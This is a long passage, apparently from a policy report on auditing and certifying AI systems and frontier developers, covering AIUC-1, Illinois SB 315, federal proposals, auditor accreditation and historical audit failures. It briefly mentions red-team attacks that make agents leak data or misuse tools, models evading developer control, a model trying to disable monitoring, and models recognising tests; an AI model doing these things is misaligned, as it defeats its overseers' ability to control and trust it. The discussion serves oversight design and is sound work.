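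Certification combines testing with a review of the vendor's procedures. Schellman, the scheme's first auditor, says that AIUC first helps the vendor close gaps in its policies and technology, then attacks the agent to see whether it can be made to leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful output. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard. Organisations with AI governance already in place may finish in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

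Some controls don't require a test. For some on CompliancePoint's list, the vendor can "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and society, and advises buyers to ask what testing supports them.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting, according to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who runs Schellman and therefore has an interest in the offering's success.

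Pairing a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification makes sense, because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent. Whether the two together are comprehensive depends on their scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which one to submit, with which tools and data. If a vendor's SOC 2 report covers its whole cloud platform but its AIUC-1 certificate covers only one customer-service agent, a buyer of its coding agent is covered only by the SOC 2 report. Desai also warns that customers can mistake favourable findings on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

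The claim of independence is harder to accept for AIUC's role. AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. A kettle certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could not also consult for its clients, but AIUC helps vendors fix problems before it tests them. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, but it doesn't run the technical tests.

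AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business. This gives AIUC a reason to test seriously when it would have to pay for harm the agent causes. It has less reason to do so when a vendor buys only the certificate or when the policy excludes the harm.

AIUC's accreditation of auditors also differs from accreditation by national bodies. BSI, which audits operational controls for AIUC-1, tells potential clients that three such bodies have accredited it. That accreditation suggests that BSI is a serious certifier, but it covers ISO/IEC 42001, not AIUC-1.

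Quarterly retesting is the scheme's clearest advantage over an annual check. If a vendor changes the underlying model just after a test, the next test may be about three months away instead of about a year. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask how many attacks AIUC tried and how many succeeded, because a failure rate of nearly 10% is still plausible after a retest in which all 30 attacks failed.

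### Process evidence and test evidence

ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 rely mainly on process evidence, such as policies, records and interviews that show how an organisation works. Benchmarks and red-teaming produce test evidence, which shows how a system behaved. AIUC-1 and the EU's notified bodies use both kinds of evidence.

A company can follow a good process and still produce an unsafe model. Suppose a supplier of medical software documents its data, tests carefully and has senior managers review every release. Its model may still misread scans from a type of machine that none of its test hospitals used. An auditor who checked the records would find that the supplier had followed its process correctly.

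An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not show that a company's risk assessments are well supported. The standard requires a company to assess its risks, and Anthropic had been certified for at least a year when METR found that one section of the company's 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The certifier did not necessarily make a mistake, because a certifier checks whether the company has a working process for assessing risks, while METR checked whether a particular argument was convincing.

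A good test result can also come from a badly run company, as Volkswagen's emissions tests did. The company doesn't even have to cheat in such an elaborate way. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a certain test by luck. If the developer tests 20 slightly different versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The report on the successful version could be entirely accurate, but a reader would need the developer's records to learn about the 19 other attempts.

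Unlike a test result, process evidence can give some information about future versions, because a company that tested its last three models properly is more likely to test the fourth. It is weaker evidence than a test result about any single version, and an organisation may behave better than usual during an audit.

For an important purchase, a buyer would want recent test results for the exact system, along with evidence about the vendor's processes showing that it did not cherry-pick the results and will repeat the tests after changes. For a similar reason, Zeltser recommends checking whether a vendor with AIUC-1 also holds ISO/IEC 42001. The two certificates can still leave a gap if they cover different parts of the company or different products.

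### A prototype that grades both

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University tried to combine the two kinds of evidence in one procedure, which they call assurance rather than auditing. In their usage, an audit mainly looks for failures in a finished system, while assurance also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it during development.

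They want outsiders to do this work because internal reviewers' conflicts of interest make their conclusions less credible. Their interviews added a practical reason, as participants described governance that was internal, improvised and specific to each project, which left people in different organisations with no shared idea of good practice. The researchers' definition of a third party is looser than ISO/IEC's, however, since it includes anybody outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify.

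The examiner identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. Interviews then cover each stage of the project, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after release. The examiner also collects data, code, models and documents, and grades each topic separately for process and outcome on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

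One topic is whether the system fits into the organisation's work. A team that planned the change and got everyone's approval can earn the top process grade but still get the bottom outcome grade if the old way of working was better in every relevant respect. A certificate that covered only the process would not show the poor outcome.

The whole system then receives one of four overall grades:

1. The examiner did not have enough access to evaluate it.
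2. It falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice.
4. It meets best practice and the state of the art.

The first grade is useful because it makes a refusal of access visible.

Kim and colleagues piloted the procedure on two systems in large organisations, with 11 interviews in total. One was a tool that labelled business documents for a private company. Interviewees said management had wanted to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The designer recalled "building something that no one was asking for". The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

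A test of the model's accuracy could easily have missed these serious problems. However, the pilots collected no data on outcomes, such as how well the models performed. The researchers therefore tested the part of their method that resembles existing management audits much more thoroughly than the part meant to go beyond them. They do not claim to have shown that better processes lead to better systems, and they say that showing this would take long studies across several fields.

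The researchers then presented the framework to six experts in auditing and governance, who mostly found it sound and easy to learn. The experts were less sure that examiners would apply it consistently. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, the kind frontier developers build. The researchers recruited all six through professional contacts, and part of the funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

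The most sceptical comment came from a lawyer at a large car company, who could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the AI system better. Other participants worried about the time and money it would take. Kim and colleagues suggest starting early in a project, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. They also propose studying whether publishing the reports regularly would pressure companies to improve.

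## Audit requirements for frontier developers and who may carry them out

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois is the first US state to impose this duty, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). At the federal level, six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

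Neither the law nor the published promise contains a method for auditing AI safety or a list of people qualified to do it. Other laws and proposals are meant to fill these gaps by licensing examiners, grading their audits and supervising their work.

### Which developers and risks Illinois covers

The audit duty applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

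The first condition may leave out important models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. One model above that threshold is enough to bring a company under the Act, but the safety framework and reports it must then produce cover only its models above the threshold. The audit could therefore leave out a model below the threshold that is more capable than the models it covers.

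The Act also covers only catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
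- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of separate patients would not qualify.

### What the auditor checks

From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

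The auditor examines whether the developer complied with these duties. The Act specifies what the framework must cover, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, much as a company does under ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that helps more than 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task, while another promises to "take such results into account". An auditor can determine whether the first company kept its promise, but almost any decision would satisfy the second company's. A vague promise also reduces the developer's risk of being fined by the state for violating its framework.

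Publication requirements partly limit this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, a requirement that will matter more once good standards exist.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. To check compliance, an auditor would have to compare the company's public statements with its private records, as METR did with Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up its research. This comparison tests whether what the company tells the public is accurate, whereas much of the rest of the audit could consist of checking that documents exist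 and that staff followed them.

The auditor does not have to examine the sections of the Act that require serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours and that protect whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore reach a favourable conclusion about a company that had failed to report an incident, unless the company's own framework promised such reports.

### Who qualifies and what they may see

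The Illinois General Assembly requires "demonstrated competence" from auditors, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has worked with such specialists could qualify, as could a technical group like METR. The Act creates no licence or register, and no state body approves the developer's choice of auditor. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether its auditor is competent, although the attorney general could later argue that an unqualified firm's work was not the audit the law requires.

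Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that in accounting refers to an established set of professional rules. An AI auditor can borrow the accountants' rules on planning the work, gathering evidence and documenting it, but those rules don't cover how many red-team attacks are enough or how to tell whether a model recognised that it was being tested. No generally accepted standard exists yet for such questions, so two competent auditors could examine the same company in very different ways.

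The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor has a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to models or interviews with staff, so an auditor who wants to run new tests would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material. That argument may be hard to win, because an auditor can check from records alone whether the company ran the tests it promised. Records are much less useful for finding out whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability.

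### The report and what follows from it

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

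These requirements would have closed many of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in evaluators' reports, where the lowest scores were for access, selection and payment. The reader of an Illinois report will at least know who did the audit and what kind of evidence the auditor saw. But the Act does not require the report to explain how the developer chose the auditor or how much it paid.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

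If the state's emergency management agency or attorney general asks for access to the report, the developer may still make the permitted redactions. An auditor could therefore describe a weakness in detail without either the public or the responsible officials being able to read about it. Brundage and colleagues recommend instead that the public see a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the whole report.

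A developer can still release a model after an unfavourable report, but the report gives the attorney general evidence, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and its fines apply to developers, so a careless auditor faces no penalty under it.

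The Act requires no audit reports before 2028. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who starts in January 2028 will have almost no compliance record to examine, because the new duties will have just begun. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, though the yearly cycle implies one.

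### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Illinois adopted much of California's and New York's approach to regulating frontier developers. Those two states' laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

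Neither law requires an outside audit, and Latham & Watkins describe Illinois's audit requirement as having "no analog" in either. California officials can therefore punish a developer for a false statement, but no independent person routinely checks whether the developer follows its published framework. Officials would normally have reason to look only after an incident, a whistleblower report or a contradiction in public documents.

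### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and companies policing themselves.

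On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the accord, which had set none itself. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

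Each company must hire its auditor a month before its own standards are due, so the auditor may have no criteria to apply at first. The auditor could use January to plan the work, but the companies have set no date for finishing the audit, as Stan points out. A company can therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

The list of commitments also does not define an external auditor. A large accounting firm, a cybersecurity consultancy and a non-profit evaluator could all call themselves external auditors, although they would look for different things. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators at work or under contract, and the list leaves open whether a company could name one of them as its auditor. METR would be an odd choice by its own past reasoning, since it objected in 2024 to people calling it an auditor when it lacked the access and the formal role.

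The accord could still produce useful information before the Illinois law does. If the six companies publish their auditors' names, terms and findings in 2027, Illinois will have examples to learn from a year before its own audits begin. Customers will learn little if the companies disclose only that they hired an auditor.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an outside assessment every six months. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would verify that the developer was reducing catastrophic risks, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A discussion draft from June would have given most of the licensing to CAISI, the part of the department that already tests new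 models.

The July bill would go beyond Illinois's requirements by making assessors hold a licence and verify that companies are reducing the risks. An Illinois auditor mainly verifies that a company followed its own framework. Verifying a reduction in risk is much harder, because an assessor would need some measure of the danger before and after a safeguard, and no such measure exists for many catastrophic risks.

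The sponsors have since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and neither it nor the two main competing proposals had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One competitor, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. No such decision now comes between test reports and a release. The other, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have a legal right to be there, unlike the teams that now work there by invitation.

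Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law as a substitute for the state's requirements, but only if the law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal law instead would violate Illinois law whenever it failed to meet the federal standard. The White House accord probably could not serve as the substitute, because a voluntary pledge does not require anyone to be audited.

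### Licensing the examiners

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois. Under SB 813, which passed in September 2026, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO), an expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues report that, under a companion bill, AB 1405, anyone who audits AI will have to be on a state register by 2029.

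Illinois will require audits but will not approve the auditors. A developer could choose an organisation designated by California for its Illinois audit, although California will not require anyone to hire the examiners it approves.

Kalkar and colleagues describe several smaller efforts. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which up to five organisations assess AI systems against risk standards written by the state. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence. The table compares the main measures.

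| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside examination of developers | Who approves the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Every year | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; in effect from January 2027 | Not required | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 | Passed | Voluntary | Government Operations Agency |
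| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | Pilot scheme | The state |
| FRONTIER AI Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Every six months | Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | External auditor hired by 31 December | Nobody named |

A licence shows that an organisation was competent to do a certain kind of work when it applied, but not how widely a particular finding applies. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only within a stated boundary, which specifies the version of the system, its purpose and users, the data and tools connected to it, the human oversight around it, and anything the examiner left out. If the developer updated the model, the examiner would have to review the finding. A result from one hospital would not automatically apply to another with different patients and procedures.

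On this view, an IVO should verify a particular service for a particular use, not a developer, a family of models or a brand. A company could advertise that its service passed for that use, but not that Claude or GPT "is verified". The use also determines whether verification is worthwhile. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an outside examiner.

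Lawmakers would decide which uses are risky enough to need examining, based on how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, and whether existing regulators can check it. Kalkar and colleagues do not want IVOs to make that choice, because IVOs could use it to steer policy towards their own priorities.

They criticise current laws and bills for concentrating on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. Their alternative would open many more companies to evaluation. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work for the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, so they have an interest in that outcome. However, the limits they propose would make each finding more modest, which does not help evaluators commercially.

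Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a company with a sound model can still have poor security or use the model carelessly in-house, and an unreleased model can also cause harm. They warn against drawing conclusions about the organisation from a test of one component.

The two proposals guard against opposite mistakes. A hospital that relied only on an audit of the developer might wrongly assume that its chatbot worked, and a regulator that relied only on product verification would miss the risks inside the developer. Developers and products need different examinations, and each report should state which kind it describes.

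### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same scope can justify very different levels of confidence. Brundage and colleagues grade that confidence with AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend mainly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for and how much of the company the auditor examines.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This level is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.

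AAL-3 and AAL-4 rely on even fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Suppose a company claims that none of its models has tried to disable monitoring during internal use. An auditor working near the bottom of the scale might read the company's investigation and a selection of logs. An auditor with better access could choose which logs to search and question the staff who handled suspicious cases. Both would miss an attempt if the company had deleted the relevant logs before they arrived. To rule this out, an auditor would need records that the company could not alter, and a way to confirm that those records cover every computer the models ran on.

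Neither of the two feasible levels of audit can rule out determined fraud, so a developer that "passed its audit" in 2028 could still have deceived its auditors. Volkswagen deceived its regulators for years, even though they had a physical car to test. Audits at these levels can still be useful because many failures are honest mistakes, and hiding a problem from an auditor who can question staff takes the cooperation of several people.

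The Illinois law does not use these levels, and its audits will not match any one of them exactly. The auditor assesses internal controls across the company and reads unredacted documents, which resembles AAL-2. If the auditor has to rely on the developer's own records and cannot test a model, the evidence will be closer to AAL-1. Auditors could reduce this uncertainty by stating a level in their reports, even though the Act does not require one.

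An audit conclusion at any level can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would thoroughly review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals and do an extra review after a new release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change from day to day. Illinois requires only the yearly report. A finding about a particular model's safeguards may be outdated before the next report, while a finding that the board oversees safety properly may still be valid.

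### Accreditation and a supervisor for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiered certifications and endorsements for specialities. Specialities make sense because few organisations are expert in all of AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance. An auditor without a biologist, for example, could bring one in from another organisation or form a consortium. The programme would let a developer or regulator check that the combined team covered every subject in the audit.

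A shortage of qualified people also makes accreditation harder. METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff roughly 11 weeks, or 27 person-weeks, to answer one question. If six developers each needed a yearly audit on ten subjects, and each subject took as much work, the audits would require about 1,650 person-weeks a year, or some 36 people working all year. This is a rough estimate, since checking compliance may take less work than answering METR's open-ended question. The number of people is small by the standards of accounting, but most people with the necessary skills work either for the developers or for the few organisations that already evaluate them.

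Accreditation mainly checks an auditor's ability before and between jobs, so somebody also has to check the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose giving this job to a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Its non-profit status is meant to let it change its rules as quickly as the industry changes.

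Kalkar and colleagues would have a similar body decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check that they still qualify over time. They leave open whether the body should be part of a government agency or stand alone.

New York City's audit rules for hiring software show why supervising auditors matters. The city required independent auditors but had nobody to supervise them, and its own reviews missed most of the problems in their audits. In Illinois, similarly, no official has to check the quality of an audit.

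Supervising auditors would be easier for frontier models in Illinois than for hiring software in New York. Thousands of employers may use hiring software, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a supervisor could re-examine every audit instead of a sample. But an auditor might complete only one or two frontier audits a year, so it would take a long time to build a record that could distinguish a good auditor from a lucky one.

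*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that could gain from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC and UL Solutions. Most contributed only to parts of the paper, and being named as authors does not mean that they or their employers endorse all of it. The paper's proposals would also impose burdens on these organisations, which currently have no supervisor.

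### Whether formal audits are premature

An audit without good criteria can become a formality. The auditor confirms that the company has a risk assessment, a test report and a responsible manager, and the company receives a favourable statement that gives little indication of whether its models are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues call this one of the most urgent problems for their own proposal. Kalkar and colleagues add that a legal duty with poorly designed institutions is open to capture, because companies will shape the rules while nobody else is ready to. They think much of the structure and knowledge an IVO system needs does not exist yet.

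In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the British government considered formal certification premature while the standards were still developing. Its first step was to convene a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and identify the skills people in the field need, as a basis for certifying professionals later. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier taken a similar view, calling the science too immature to certify that a system is safe.

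Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because companies continue to judge themselves in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot replace an audit, since many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. The standards may also not arrive. The EU's standards for high-risk AI were late even with a legal deadline approaching, and the EU postponed the deadline.

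Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 developed in the opposite order, with companies obtaining certificates before there was a standard for certifiers' competence. The drafters of that later standard could draw on existing practice. No one has shown whether the early certificates were worse than the later ones.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the auditor must certify. An auditor can already establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its board saw the results, and whether its public statements match its private records. Answering these questions about past events takes access and ordinary care more than new science. METR answered one of them at Anthropic within three months. But current tests cannot support a certification that a model poses no catastrophic risk.

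Illinois mostly requires the first kind of statement, so its audit requirement is not obviously too early, though readers may mistake a finding of substantial compliance for a finding of safety. The July version of the FRONTIER AI Act came closer to requiring the second kind, because assessors would have had to verify that developers were actually reducing the risks. Licensing the assessors would not have been enough, since even the most competent assessor needs a valid way to measure that reduction.

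## Independence, payment, access and liability of auditors

An accreditation body can establish that auditors are able to find a fault. Whether they look hard enough and report it depends more on who chose and paid them, what they could examine, and what consequences they would face for a mistake. AI auditing is too new to offer much evidence on these factors, but there is some from older kinds of auditing, including a large randomised experiment.

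### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards look good on paper. Audit team members need relevant degrees, the regulator recertifies teams every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification.

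Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would produce more honest audits. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
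- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to take the measurements and earn a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

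The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

The ordinary audits greatly overstated compliance. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings put only 41% within it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. They had apparently made up numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Plants also paid too little for proper audits. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind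 of plant in the study.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance became about 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

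About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, since the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports gave these plants the most reason to cut pollution, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

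Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because an auditor who is paid more can still invent readings, and repeat readings do little good if plants can keep choosing lenient firms. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus worked. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effects could fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

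### How much of Gujarat applies to AI

A college can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. Somebody can rerun an AI benchmark in much the same way, so a scheme that paid AI auditors for accuracy could work for test results. There is no equivalent check for an opinion such as METR's that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. A second team could review the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion, but a disagreement would show only that the evidence allows more than one interpretation.

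Random checks also deter less when auditors have few clients. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that the team faces at least one is:

1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96%

For an AI auditor with two clients, the same calculation gives 36%. Checks would therefore have to cover nearly all frontier AI audits.

The finding about written safeguards applies more easily to AI audits. Gujarat already had rules on auditor qualifications, rotation and penalties, but auditors still made up pollution readings because the plants chose and paid them. Illinois also has rules on fees and financial ties, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm.

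### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its books, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

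A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and given up auditing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, and it stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

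The audited company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, had argued that companies should be required to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

Two studies suggest that inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, helped. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors in countries that barred its inspectors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures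 after inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

Neither study measured directly whether the accounts were correct. Inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They choose many audits because they look risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower. The American experience suggests that inspecting AI auditors would be worthwhile even if developers keep paying them, though two decades of inspection have not made bad audits rare.

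### Breast implants with a valid certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to some 300,000 women, and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. The implants carried a CE marking, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland, as the notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's purchase records or tested an implant. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspections. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

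Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body's duties were. In February 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply with the rules had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left the question of when a notified body that failed in these duties owed patients money to national law.

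National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in a separate case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too.

The EU changed the duties of notified bodies in its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires them to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

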